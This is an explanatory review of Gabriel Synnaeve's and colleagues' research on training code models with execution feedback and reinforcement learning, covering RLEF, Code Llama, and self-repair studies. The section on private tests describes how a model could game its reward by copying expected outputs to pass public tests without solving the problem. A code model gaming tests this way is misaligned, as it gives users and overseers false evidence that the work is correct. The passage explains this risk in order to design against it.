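# Gabriel Synnaeve's research on execution feedback and reinforcement learning for code models

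## Up to mid-2024: why code models gained little from running their own programs

Gabriel Synnaeve is a research scientist at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, and works on code models, large language models that write and edit programs. Since 2023, Synnaeve and colleagues have tried to improve these models with execution feedback, the information returned by running a program, such as test results, error messages and time-outs. The best-known result is RLEF (reinforcement learning with execution feedback), an October 2024 method that trains a model to revise its code after failed tests. Jonas Gehring led that work, and Synnaeve was its last author, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher.

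Synnaeve worked on AI for games before he worked on language models. His Facebook AI staff biography, *Gabriel Synnaeve*, records a 2012 doctorate on Bayesian models for real-time strategy games, a bot that came fourth in a StarCraft competition the same year, and a move to FAIR in 2015. ML Anthology's publication list, *Synnaeve, Gabriel*, includes StarCraft papers from 2017 and 2018 and a 2022 paper on translating code with the help of automated unit tests. A StarCraft bot acts, observes the game's response, and acts again, whereas code models of the early 2020s mostly learned without such a loop.

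### Prediction, tests and rewards

Training adjusts a language model to make each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text more probable, given the tokens before it. For a problem description D and a reference program with tokens w₁ to w_T, training minimises the sum of −log p(w_t | w₁…w_{t−1}, D) over all positions t, and this sum does not depend on whether a program runs.

In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) described two problems with training models to reproduce reference programs. During training the model always continues from correct tokens, but in use it continues from its own output, so mistakes accumulate. Resemblance to a reference program is also a poor guide to correctness, because one stray space can break a Python program that otherwise matches the reference exactly.

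A unit test instead checks a program's behaviour, in its simplest form by pairing an input with the output that a correct program should give. Programming contests print a few such tests in the problem statement and keep others hidden to judge submissions. In experiments on code models, the model may receive the results of public tests while it works, and researchers use private tests to judge whether its final program is correct.

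Reinforcement learning can use a test result directly, with no reference program to copy. It treats the model as a policy, a rule for choosing the next action, where each action is a token the model writes. A rollout is one whole attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the final answer. Each rollout receives a reward, a number that might be 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then makes the choices in better-than-expected rollouts more likely and the choices in the others less likely. PPO, the algorithm used in much of this work, gets the expected reward from a second model trained to predict it.

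Models also choose tokens partly at random, so a second request for the same program can produce a different answer. Every repair method therefore has a simple alternative, independent sampling, which draws several fresh solutions without showing the model its earlier ones and uses the tests to choose among them. The usual measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k fresh programs is correct. Contest benchmarks often use n@k, the expected share of problems solved when n solutions, chosen from k responses, are submitted for judging. In *RLEF* (2024), Gehring, Zheng and colleagues count every turn (one response by the model) towards k, so a first try and two repairs count the same as three fresh tries.

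Suppose a model solves a certain problem 20% of the time and has a budget of three responses. Suppose the public tests also always recognise a correct program, so that submitting only one of the three (1@3) loses nothing. Three fresh tries succeed with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. One try followed by up to two repairs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8 × (1 − r)², where r is the chance that a repair works after a failure. That is 35.2% if r is 10% and 60.8% if r is 30%. The two strategies break even when r is 20%, the success rate of a fresh try. Repair therefore beats starting over only if the model is more likely to succeed with its broken program and an error message in the prompt than without them.

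### Code Llama: execution as a filter

Meta's Code Llama, a family of code models from August 2023, made modest use of execution to select training data. Synnaeve was last author and, like Gehring, one of five core contributors. The team trained Llama 2, a general language model, on a further 500 billion tokens, mostly code (a trillion for the largest version, which came later).

In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) used models to generate programming questions and answers for training the instruction-following variant, because hiring professional developers to write them is expensive. Llama 2 70B wrote 62,000 interview-style questions, of which about 52,000 were distinct. For each of these, Code Llama 7B, the smallest model in the family, wrote unit tests and ten Python solutions. The team ran the tests and kept the first solution that passed, along with its question and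 tests. About 14,000 questions, roughly a quarter, produced a training example.

The team made no further use of the failed programs or their error messages. The filter also depended on the quality of its tests. The same model wrote both the tests and the solutions, so if it misread a question the same way both times, a wrong solution could pass. The team chose the 7B model because they found ten tries from it more efficient than fewer tries from the 34B model for the same amount of computation.

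Code Llama's scores show that resampling was a strong alternative to execution feedback. The 13B version solved 36.0% of HumanEval's 164 short Python tasks with one answer, 69.4% within ten and 89.8% within a hundred. A user with tests to run could therefore often find a correct program by sampling more answers.

### Repair against resampling

The more ambitious use of execution is self-repair, in which the model receives its own failed program with the error and tries to correct it. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) tests whether this beats generating new programs when repairs count against the budget. The experiments used Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and 300 problems from APPS, a harder collection drawn from coding websites.

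In their set-up, the model first writes a set of independent programs. If none passes, it gets each program back with its error message, and writes a short explanation of the fault and a corrected version. On APPS, GPT-4 with two first programs and ten repairs of each had 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 fresh programs. With ten first programs and one repair of each, it had 1.05 times the pass rate of 20 fresh programs. GPT-4's best setting gained 8%. Code Llama gained up to 10% on HumanEval, while GPT-3.5 gained very little on APPS as a whole.

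Repair did give GPT-3.5 a relative gain of up to 34% on the competition-level problems in APPS. That fits the arithmetic above, since repair has a lower baseline to beat when fresh samples rarely succeed. But Olausson and colleagues found no reliable way to predict when repair would help. Easier problems raise the success rates of both repairs and fresh samples.

The researchers attributed this to the models being bad at diagnosing faults. When a stronger model wrote the explanations, the weaker model's repairs did better than both its own self-repair and plain resampling. The researchers then had 16 people explain the faults in 40 failed GPT-4 programs. GPT-4 could often write the fix once a person had explained the fault. Its repairs succeeded 52.6% of the time with the human explanations, against 33.3% with its own. On competition-level problems the rates were 14.67% and 3.67%. GPT-4's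 explanations were plainly inaccurate in 32 cases out of 80, compared with 7 out of 80 for the human ones.

A year later, in *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) examined the cost of more elaborate systems by re-running three of them: Reflexion, in which the model reflects on why its code failed before trying again; LDB, which debugs the failed program; and LATS, which searches through alternative solutions. They compared these with some very simple baselines. One asks the same model again, up to five times, until the example tests pass. Another, "warming", does the same but gradually raises the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. A third, "escalation", starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

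Over five runs on HumanEval, the best of the elaborate systems was not significantly more accurate than warming. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that it was still unclear whether reflection and debugging help models write code, and said that results might differ on harder tasks. HumanEval also left little room for improvement, since Olausson and colleagues had already found that GPT-3.5 scored close to the ceiling on it.

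Gehring and colleagues later relied on both papers but somewhat overstated their findings. They credited Olausson and colleagues with showing that multiple rounds of repair do not work, but that experiment had only one round, in which several repairs of the same program were sampled in parallel. They also wrote that Kapoor and colleagues had found independent sampling better at equal sampling budgets, but that study compared costs in dollars, and its accuracy results were closer to a tie.

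Retrying and raising the sampling temperature also involve running the code, since the test results determine when to stop. The rest of the feedback, about where and how the program failed, added little. Even this narrower finding was a problem for anyone who wanted models to learn from their errors. Both groups prompted existing models, none of which they had trained to repair code.

### Execution as a score

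Other researchers did train models on execution results, but mostly gave the model only a score. In CodeRL, Le and colleagues used four reward levels: −1.0 for a program that does not compile, −0.6 for one that crashes, −0.3 for one that fails a test and +1.0 for one that passes them all. They subtracted from each reward the reward of a baseline program, which the model writes by always picking the most likely token. A program that fails a test therefore gets +0.7 if this baseline program does not compile. A second network, the critic, learned to predict the test outcome and helped assign credit to individual tokens. With this training and a final round of refinement or repair, a model with 770 million parameters solved 2.69% of APPS problems with one program per problem and 20.98% with a thousand.

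CodeRL did pass some error information to a separate repair model. When all the programs first generated for a problem failed, this model received the most promising ones, along with the kind of failure and a subtype such as "syntax error". It had learned by imitation from pairs of failed programs and reference solutions. The generator, which was trained with reinforcement learning, received only the score.

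PPOCoder, the method in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), also gave its reward at the end of generation. The reward combined syntactic correctness, functional correctness and structural similarity to working code.

Xu, Fu and colleagues used a simpler recipe in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). They trained Code Llama 34B with PPO, using one response per problem and a reward of 10 if the program passed all tests and 0 if it did not. On CodeContests, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, the model solved 22.4% of the test set when it could submit ten of the thousand programs it generated for each problem. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same model reached 15.2%, and AlphaCode, DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter contest system, had reached 16.4%.

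The gain from PPO depended heavily on the settings. With small training batches and none of the other adjustments, the model trained with PPO solved 7.7% of problems at a thousand samples, compared with 12.0% for the fine-tuned model. With larger batches and two further changes, it solved 21.4%.

By April 2024 there was good evidence that training on test results could improve a code model. But the training still aimed at a single response, and the best scores required a thousand responses per problem. A pass-or-fail reward carries very little information about any one attempt, and it is available only in training, whereas error messages are also available when a user runs the program. Gehring and colleagues responded by giving their model the feedback both as a reward and as text to act on.

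### The argument for grounding

Synnaeve had set out the general idea in *Grounding LLMs in Execution* (2024), a talk given on 23 May 2024 at IHES, a mathematics institute near Paris. He said that language models are trained in a very simple way, and that many of the properties people ascribe to them are already in the training data. Newer training methods try to ground the models in the effects of what they generate, which for code means feeding back the result of running it.

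At a meeting on mathematics and language models, Synnaeve drew a parallel with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Lean proofs are often written with tactics, short commands that each transform the statement still to be proved. Lean either rejects a tactic with an error or returns what remains to be shown, and a model that predicts proof steps could learn from that response much as a code model could learn from a failed test. Synnaeve hoped more broadly that a loop between free generation and a formal system would bring the informal and formal uses of language models closer together.

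Theorem proving in Lean has a similar feedback loop, but passing tests establishes less than an accepted proof does. Once Lean accepts a complete proof, the statement as written in Lean is proved. A program that passes its unit tests has given the right output on those inputs but may fail on others. A code model that learns from tests can therefore learn to pass them without writing a correct program, which is one reason to keep some tests private. Synnaeve returned to the subject in 2024, after RLEF was released, in a keynote titled *Grounding LLMs in Code Execution* at the Hacker-Cup AI competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

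## October 2024: how RLEF trains a model to use test results

In RLEF, a code model writes a program, gets the errors from running it on the sample tests and tries again, roughly as a contest entrant would. Gehring and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a correct final program more likely. They started from the Instruct versions of Llama 3.0 and 3.1, Meta's general-purpose models, which already followed the instructions well enough that they didn't first need training on examples of program repair.

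### From problem to final program

One of the paper's examples comes from the 70-billion-parameter model after training. The problem gives two integers, l and r, and asks for the largest value of a mod b (the remainder when a is divided by b), where l ≤ b ≤ a ≤ r. The prompt asks for a Python solution and contains the problem statement, which includes one public test with four cases. In one case, l is 8 and r is 26, and the answer is 12, the remainder of 26 divided by 14.

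The model's first program printed half of r, rounded down, unless l was too large for that to work. This was right in three of the four cases, but when l was 8 and r was 26, the program incorrectly printed 13. The training software ran the program and added a message to the dialogue with the test input, the expected output, the program's actual output and an instruction to try again.

The model then wrote a program that set a to r, tried every b from l to r and kept the largest remainder. This method is correct, but in the last case, where l is 1 and r is 999,999,999, it needs about a billion steps, or roughly two minutes. The feedback was that execution had taken too long. The third program calculated the best b directly, as half of r, rounded down, plus one, or as l if l was larger. It needed only one division per case and passed both the public and the private tests.

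At each turn, the prompt contains the problem, all the model's earlier programs and the feedback on each. For a failed test, the feedback reports one of four errors: a wrong output, a crash with Python's trace of where it happened, a time-out, or running out of memory. A program has ten seconds and one gigabyte of memory per test unless the problem sets its own limits.

The attempt ends when a program passes all the public tests or the model has used its three turns. The last program is then run on the private tests. If a program passes the public tests but has a fault they miss, the model can't revise it, even if it has turns left.

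### Why the reward needs private tests

When a program gives a wrong answer, the feedback includes the correct one. After its first failure in the example, the model could therefore have passed the public test with a program that just printed 0, 1, 12 and 499999999. If the reward depended on that test alone, training would reinforce copying the answers. Private tests use other inputs, so a program with copied answers fails them. Gehring and colleagues also split the tests because running a few public ones between turns is faster than running the whole suite.

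The public tests are a limited check, because problems in the two evaluation sets have between one and seven of them, with a median of one. The reward is therefore only as reliable as the private tests. The team took its problems from CodeContests, which DeepMind released with AlphaCode. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes how DeepMind added generated tests to the original ones. This cut the rate of false positives (incorrect programs that pass every test) from 30–60% in earlier datasets to 4%.

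Another example in the RLEF paper appears to be one of the remaining false positives. The problem asks for a series of sums of remainders over a list of up to 200,000 numbers. The model's second program passed all the tests, and Gehring and colleagues remark only that a more efficient approach would be preferable. But the program recalculates every sum from scratch, so it would have to compute more than two quadrillion remainders for the longest permitted list. At the speed of the billion-step program above, that would take about ten years. The tests for this problem evidently contained no list nearly that long, and a program like this would have earned the full reward during training.

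### The reward

At turn t the model receives the dialogue so far, c_t, and writes a response, a_t. The task reward r(s_t, a_t), where s_t stands for the state of the attempt at that turn, can be:

- +1 if the attempt is over and the program passes all public and private tests;
- −1 if the attempt is over and the program fails any test;
- −0.2 if the response does not contain valid code.

A valid program that fails a public test before the last turn gets 0. Invalid code gets −0.2 because, in early experiments, models sometimes produced it before the last turn, where it would otherwise not have directly reduced their reward. This scheme is coarser than CodeRL's, which scored a crash differently from a wrong answer. In RLEF, the model gets that distinction from the feedback text.

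The full reward also includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

R(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) − β log [π(a_t | c_t) / ρ(a_t | c_t)]

Here π(a_t | c_t) is the probability of the response under the model in training, ρ(a_t | c_t) is its probability under the starting model, and β = 0.05 sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response more probable than it was before, the logarithm is positive and the reward falls. The penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour and makes it less likely to produce only a narrow set of answers.

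The probability of a whole response is normally the product of its token probabilities, so the penalty for drift grows with the response's length. Suppose training has made every token in a 300-token program 10% more probable. The ratio of the products is then 1.1 to the power of 300, its logarithm is about 28.6, and the penalty is 1.43, more than the reward for solving the problem. A 30-token response with the same drift per token would lose only 0.14. The model could therefore reduce its penalty by writing less, especially in the turns before the last. Gehring and colleagues instead used the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which averages the drift over the tokens. Both responses in this example then lose about 0.005.

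### From reward to update

The second model that PPO needs, the value model, also starts from Llama, but with a new output layer that produces a single number. Given the dialogue c_t, it predicts the total reward from that turn to the end of the attempt. The advantage of a response is the actual total minus this prediction:

A_t = R(s_t, a_t) + R(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + … + R(s_T, a_T) − V(c_t)

T is the last turn and V(c_t) is the predicted value. Later rewards are not discounted. The October 2024 version of the paper has only R(s_t, a_t) − V(c_t), which, taken literally, would give an early turn no credit for a success two turns later. The later version defines the return as the sum.

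In this example, the model's first response contains no valid code, its second is a valid program that fails a public test, and its third passes every test. The table omits the drift penalty and uses predicted values invented for illustration. A prediction of −0.2 corresponds to a 40% chance of success (0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1), −0.4 to 30% and −0.5 to 25%.

| Turn | Response | Task reward | Total from here on | Predicted value | Advantage |
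|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No valid code | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Valid program, fails a public test | 0 | 1 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | Program passes all tests | +1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

All three advantages are positive, so the update makes all three responses more likely, including the first, which has no valid code. The −0.2 penalty only makes the increase for that response smaller. Its advantage would have been 1.2 if it had contained a valid program that failed the tests. If the third program had failed instead of passing, the totals would have been −1.2, −1 and −1, and the advantages −1.0, −0.6 and −0.5. A single rollout therefore gives little indication of which turn mattered. The method relies on many rollouts, in which attempts with a useless first turn should succeed less often than the rest.

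PPO then adjusts the model one token at a time. Each token in a response gets that response's normalised advantage. PPO raises the probability of a token if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, but the incentive stops once the probability has moved 20% in that direction from its value before the update. This limit prevents a few lucky or unlucky attempts from changing the model too much at once.

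The team also had to correct for stale data. Some processors generate attempts while others update the model, so an attempt may come from a slightly older version. A token counts for proportionately less if the current model is less likely to write it than the older version was.

### One value per turn

In RLEF, the policy therefore generates text and learns token by token, while the value model makes one prediction per turn, from the last token of the prompt. In early experiments, Gehring and colleagues preferred this hybrid to having both work at the token level or both at the turn level.

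They later tested the choice by training the 8B model with a value prediction for every token and all other settings unchanged. The model solved 16.0% of the test problems at 1@3 with one value per turn, and 13.7% with one per token. On the validation problems, the scores were 17.2% and 13.1%. One value per turn scored higher on both sets, but the evidence is modest because the gap on the test set is about four problems out of 165.

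A year later, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) offered a possible explanation in *Turn-PPO*. They pointed out that a token-level value model handles two very different kinds of step, because text grows one token at a time within a response, but a whole block of outside text, such as an error report, arrives at once between responses. They argued that this mixture pushes the value model towards averaged, less accurate predictions. Their method, which treats a complete response as a single action, did better than token-level PPO on a simulated shopping site and a box-pushing puzzle. It goes further than RLEF by also applying PPO's limits to whole responses.

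More recent work suggests that token-level values help when added to turn-level ones. In *VETTA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one value network with two outputs, one for turns and one for tokens. The turn's advantage sets the overall credit for a response. The average token advantage over the response is subtracted from each token's advantage, so the token advantages only shift credit between tokens within the response. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the combination had a higher average success rate than either level alone, both on the shopping site and on household tasks in a text world. None of the benchmarks involved writing code, so it is unclear whether RLEF would benefit from the same change.

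### Training on CodeContests

CodeContests has 13,328 training problems, of which the team discarded 669. According to the first version of the paper, they discarded only 115, because those problems had no public tests. The team used a separate validation set of 117 problems to choose settings and to pick the best version of each model during training. They did not use the 165 test problems for either purpose, so the test scores are safer to quote than the validation scores.

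All the training problems are older than the evaluation problems, so the model cannot have learned the test solutions from this training set. It may still have seen them during Llama's earlier general training, because CodeContests had been public for two years when Llama 3.1 came out. Any such leak would raise the scores both before and after RLEF, so the change in score is more informative than the scores themselves.

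Training took 12,000 updates for the 8B model and 8,000 for the 70B model, each on 256 rollouts. The smaller model therefore made about three million attempts, or some 240 per problem, and the larger made about two million. A run lasted around 20 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, with 288 for the 8B model (roughly 5,800 processor-hours) and 2,304 for the 70B model (roughly 46,000). More than half of the processors generated attempts, and the rest updated the networks. The separate value model requires additional computation. GRPO, an alternative to PPO in later work, doesn't use one.

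### The results and their date

The table shows the percentage of CodeContests problems solved before and after RLEF. The 1@3 rows are for one attempt of up to three turns, and the 10@100 rows are for about 33 such attempts.

| Model | Budget | Validation, before → after | Test, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 8B | 1@3 | 4.1 → 12.5 | 3.2 → 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1@3 | 8.9 → 17.2 | 10.5 → 16.0 |
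| Llama 3.1 70B | 1@3 | 25.9 → 37.5 | 27.5 → 40.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10@100 | 21.7 → 29.8 | 24.8 → 28.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10@100 | 50.2 → 54.5 | 50.3 → 54.5 |

With three responses, the 70B model gained 12.6 percentage points on the test set, or about 21 problems. The older Llama 3.0 8B nearly quadrupled its score, from a very low base. With a hundred responses, the models gained only about four points on the test set. Gehring and colleagues saw this as further evidence that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, which matters more when it can submit several.

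The best earlier system on the test set was AlphaCodium, a fixed sequence of prompts around an existing model. Ridnik, Kredo and Friedman (2024), in *Code Generation with AlphaCodium*, had the model describe the problem, explain the public tests, propose and rank solutions, invent six to eight more tests, and then write and repair a program. Each solution took 15 to 20 calls to the model, so five submissions took about a hundred. With GPT-4, the system solved 29% of the test problems, up from 12% with a single direct prompt. The RLEF-trained 70B model solved 40.1% with one submission and at most three calls. (In the running text of their paper, Gehring and colleagues give 38.0 for this result, but their tables have 40.1.)

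Part of that lead came from the starting model. Before any RLEF training, Llama 3.1 70B already solved 27.5% of the test problems with three responses, almost as many as AlphaCodium solved with a hundred. AlphaCodium also scored higher on the validation set, with 44% against 37.5% for one RLEF attempt. Still, the comparison supports the claim that a trained model could match or beat an elaborate prompting system on the test set with a small fraction of the calls. RLEF required a training run to do this, which AlphaCodium did not need.

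The scores were a record in October 2024, and the paper's abstract called them state of the art. By the ICML conference in July 2025, Gehring and colleagues had changed the wording to "outperforming previous work". In a summary for general readers, they added that models trained to reason at length had also made significant gains on coding questions.

Language models have since become much better at contest programming. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system that scored 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the human contestants. The best human contestant scored 498.27.

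## What the experiments show about self-repair

The 70B model's score on CodeContests rose from 27.5% to 40.1%. The model may have learned to repair its programs, but better first programs or more varied guesses would also raise the score of a three-turn rollout. Gehring and colleagues ran several experiments to separate these explanations, and other groups have since tested similar training on other models.

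### Three responses, with and without feedback

The most direct test limits the model to three responses per problem, which it uses either to write three independent programs or to write one and revise it up to twice after feedback. The table gives the percentage of problems solved each way (1@3). HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are collections of short Python tasks with extra tests, and RLEF training did not use either.

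| Model | CodeContests test, independent → feedback | MBPP+, independent → feedback | HumanEval+, independent → feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 → 10.5 | 58.3 → 60.5 | 65.3 → 63.9 |
| 8B after RLEF | 9.7 → 16.0 | 57.0 → 63.1 | 67.5 → 69.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 → 27.4 | 66.9 → 70.2 | 73.2 → 75.0 |
| 70B after RLEF | 30.3 → 40.1 | 67.6 → 72.2 | 78.6 → 80.4 |
| GPT-4o | 25.3 → 24.3 | 68.8 → 71.7 | 82.8 → 80.7 |

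On CodeContests, feedback raised the 70B model's score by 1.2 points before RLEF and by 9.8 points afterwards. It lowered the 8B model's score by 1.3 points before RLEF and raised it by 6.3 afterwards. The 8B model's score with independent samples fell from 11.8 to 9.7, so better fresh attempts can't explain its improvement.

The independent samples may have been at a disadvantage, though, because the team drew them at a temperature of 0.2, which makes a model's answers more alike, and reinforcement learning tends to reduce variety further. A separate experiment at temperature 1.0 is fairer in this respect. For a fixed number of responses, the team compared independent samples with rollouts of up to three, five or ten turns, and submitted ten programs per problem. Before RLEF, the 8B model mostly did best with independent samples. After RLEF, longer rollouts consistently beat independent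 samples for both models, and five turns worked best.

The evidence for transfer is weaker than it appears from the scores. On HumanEval+, training raised the 70B model's score by 5.4 points both with feedback and with independent samples, so the model improved at the tasks without benefiting more from feedback. On MBPP+, its benefit from feedback rose only from 3.3 to 4.6 points. The 8B model provides better evidence of transferable repair, since its benefit from feedback increased on both benchmarks.

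### Feedback from the wrong problem

Both trained models corrected more errors of every type on the public tests, and they changed their programs more between turns. The untrained models often returned the same program even when the feedback showed an error. Larger changes could mean better repair, or just that the model was trying something else.

Gehring and colleagues gave the trained models feedback from an unrelated problem. They ran an incorrect solution to that problem against that problem's tests and showed the model the result. The rollout still ended if the model's program passed the public tests for the problem it was solving.

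The models corrected far fewer errors with this random feedback. Pass@1, here the chance that a single rollout succeeds, was lower than with real feedback, and the gap widened as the turn limit rose. Pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten rollouts succeeds, was only slightly lower. The models could still find many solutions by trying different programs, but they needed real feedback to find them reliably in one rollout. Gehring and colleagues attribute a major part of RLEF's gain to better first programs and more variety between attempts.

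However, an expected output from another problem can mislead a model that relies on feedback, so part of the drop with random feedback may come from misleading information rather than the loss of useful information. Telling the model only that its program had failed would have separated these two effects.

More feedback did not reliably help. The team ran each program on 20 tests, including private ones, and showed the trained models up to eight of the failures. The 70B model improved from 37.5% to 40.4% on the validation set. On the test set it reached 41.2%, a gain of either 3.2 or 1.1 points, depending on which of the paper's two baseline figures is right. The 8B model gained 0.9 points on the validation set and lost 1.6 on the test set.

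### How much of the gain needs multi-turn training

Comparing several other ways of preparing the same models helps locate the source of the gain. The scores are for the CodeContests test set, with up to three responses.

| Preparation | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 27.5 |
| Example rollouts in the prompt | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Fine-tuning on successful rollouts | 10.0 | 27.2 |
| Single-turn reinforcement learning | 10.9 | 32.9 |
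| Single-turn reinforcement learning plus a repair model | 12.6 | – |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning without feedback | 10.9 | – |
| RLEF | 16.0 | 40.1 |

Single-turn training rewards the model for one program and never shows it feedback. The 70B model trained this way solved 32.9% of the problems when the team let it revise its programs. So 5.4 points of RLEF's 12.6-point gain did not require multi-turn training. The split is similar on the validation set, at 5.2 of 11.6 points. The 8B model gained almost nothing from single-turn training.

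The remaining 7.2 points for the 70B model amount to about 12 of the 165 problems. A score near 40% on that many problems has a standard error of up to √(0.4 × 0.6 / 165), or 3.8 points. Both models attempted the same problems, so the standard error of the difference should be smaller than if they had attempted separate sets, but the paper doesn't report it. The gap is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

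Fine-tuning on successful rollouts did not produce the same result and left the 70B model's score unchanged. The team sampled 100 rollouts per training problem from the original 70B model, kept the 313,639 that succeeded, and trained on the last response in each.

The team trained the separate repair model on 1.48 million failed programs, each paired with a randomly chosen correct solution to the same problem. Because that solution might use a completely different method, the model may have learned to replace programs more than to fix them. It helped a little, but the combination still scored 3.4 points below RLEF.

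In the control without feedback, the model received a request to try again instead of the test results. It also always had to write three programs, with no early stop, so it could replace a correct program with a wrong one. The 5.1-point gap between this control and RLEF therefore measures the value of both knowing when to stop and seeing the error messages.

### Self-correction without feedback

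That control may also have been a weak baseline, because plain multi-turn training seems to teach revision poorly when there is no feedback. A month before RLEF, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Google's Gemini models to answer twice, with only a warning before the second attempt that the first might contain an error. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the models learned to give the best first answer they could and then leave it mostly unchanged, which gets as much reward on the training problems as learning to correct mistakes.

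Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first stage rewards the model's second answer while keeping its first answer close to the original model's, so the model can't collect the reward by improving its first answer. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus, α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the first and second answers and α sets the bonus's size. The bonus is positive when the model corrects a wrong answer and negative when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

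On HumanEval, Gemini 1.0 Pro trained this way improved from 52.4% on its first attempt to 64.6% on its second, compared with 53.7% to 56.7% for the untrained model. On mathematics problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash gained 4.4 points between attempts when trained with the full method and 2.2 when trained without the first stage. A rise between turns therefore does not by itself show that a model uses execution feedback, which makes the random-feedback test more important to RLEF's claim.

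RLEF may have avoided this collapse because its model gets another turn only after failing a public test, when repeating the same program is certain to fail again. But feedback does not always prevent the collapse. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which covers writing code that reproduces charts, found that training on whole rollouts led its model to repeat its code, and attributed this to the base model's inability to correct itself. *MM-ReCoder* also trained the second turn alone before training on whole rollouts, much as SCoRe does. RLEF's simpler method may depend on starting from a model that can already repair some programs.

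### Repair against variety

Synnaeve was also last author of *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (2024), a prompting study led by Kunhao Zheng and Juliette Decugis that appeared in the same month as RLEF. The team found that at equal budgets, feedback alone usually added less than two points on CodeContests and sometimes lowered the score. GPT-4o scored 27.6% with three independent programs and 23.1% with feedback.

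Feedback was more useful when prompts asked the model to reason, for example by explaining the problem before writing code. With such prompts, Llama 3.1 405B solved 40.1% of the problems in three responses, compared with 32.9% for plain independent samples. This matches the score of the RLEF-trained 70B model without additional training, but the 405B model is almost six times as large.

Zheng and colleagues compared four kinds of feedback: a bare pass-or-fail message, reports on failed tests, reports on all tests, and a debugger's record of the program's variables. The simpler kinds worked best for most models. More detailed feedback also made successive programs more alike. They argued that small edits suit simple bugs, while hard problems need different approaches.

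They then took successful rollouts produced with the reasoning prompts, removed the prompts, and fine-tuned the 70B model on the results. Its score with feedback rose from 24.1% to 29.7%, and they attributed much of the gain to greater variety among the programs within a rollout. Fine-tuning had failed in the RLEF experiments, where the rollouts came from plain prompts, so the quality of the examples probably explains the different result.

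RLEF seems to increase variety within a rollout but reduce it across rollouts, which would explain why the 70B model gained so much less with a hundred responses than with three.

### Later tests by other groups

Models that haven't been trained to use execution feedback, or at least small ones, can still do worse when they revise a failed program than when they start afresh, which is the problem RLEF addressed. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, compared retries on MBPP+ using Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. After up to eight retries, the smallest model had solved 74.9% of the tasks when it started afresh each time and 68.8% when the prompt included its failed program and the test results. At 7 billion parameters, the two methods were statistically tied. Giving a model the test results brought no measurable improvement over telling it only that its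 program had failed. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh.

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, found a larger role for test results with models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment covered 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Starting afresh solved 26 cases, and showing the model its failed program with facts from the tests also solved 26. Showing it the failed program alone solved only 8. The facts offset the harm of seeing the failed program but gave no advantage over starting afresh.

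Both results are consistent with RLEF, because neither researcher trained the models to use feedback. The results also support its premise, and the near-identical retries match what Gehring and colleagues saw in Llama before training.

The best independent evidence that training improves repair comes from Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on a multi-turn coding task. They inserted a wrong step into rollouts and had the trained and untrained models continue from the same point. The trained model solved 38.5% of these cases, compared with 22.9% for the untrained model. Better first programs can't account for this difference, because both models inherited the same error. But the experiment did not test whether the trained model used the feedback, so it might have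 succeeded by discarding the faulty program.

From ordinary points in a rollout, the trained model wrote the better next program only 46.8% of the time. With a quarter of the usual ten-turn limit, it also solved fewer problems within eight rollouts than the untrained model, 29.2% compared with 34.0%. With all ten turns, it solved more, 59.0% compared with 48.3%. Zhu and colleagues largely removed this trade-off by varying the turn limit during training, which raised the trained model's scores to 38.1% with the shorter limit and 61.2% with all ten turns. The fall in the 8B RLEF model's independent-sample score looks like the same trade-off.

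*MURPHY* (2025) also found that training mainly improves the attempts made after feedback. It adapts GRPO so that a failed program earns credit if one of its revisions succeeds. With OLMo-2 7B, another open model, it scored 6.2 points above the best competing method on HumanEval after three attempts, while first attempts changed little. The team did not rerun RLEF because of the compute required. *ReVeal* (2025), which trains a model to write and check its own programs, also outperformed single-turn training.

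### Is multi-turn reinforcement learning necessary?

Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) argued in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* that RLEF's kind of training is needlessly complicated. Whether a program is correct doesn't depend on what the model wrote before it, so a perfect programmer could recover from any failed attempt in one step. They call such a task "one-step recoverable", so they see no need to work out which earlier turn deserves credit for a later success. Their method, µCODE, trains a second model to score programs and teaches the code-writing model to imitate the highest-scoring program found for each problem.

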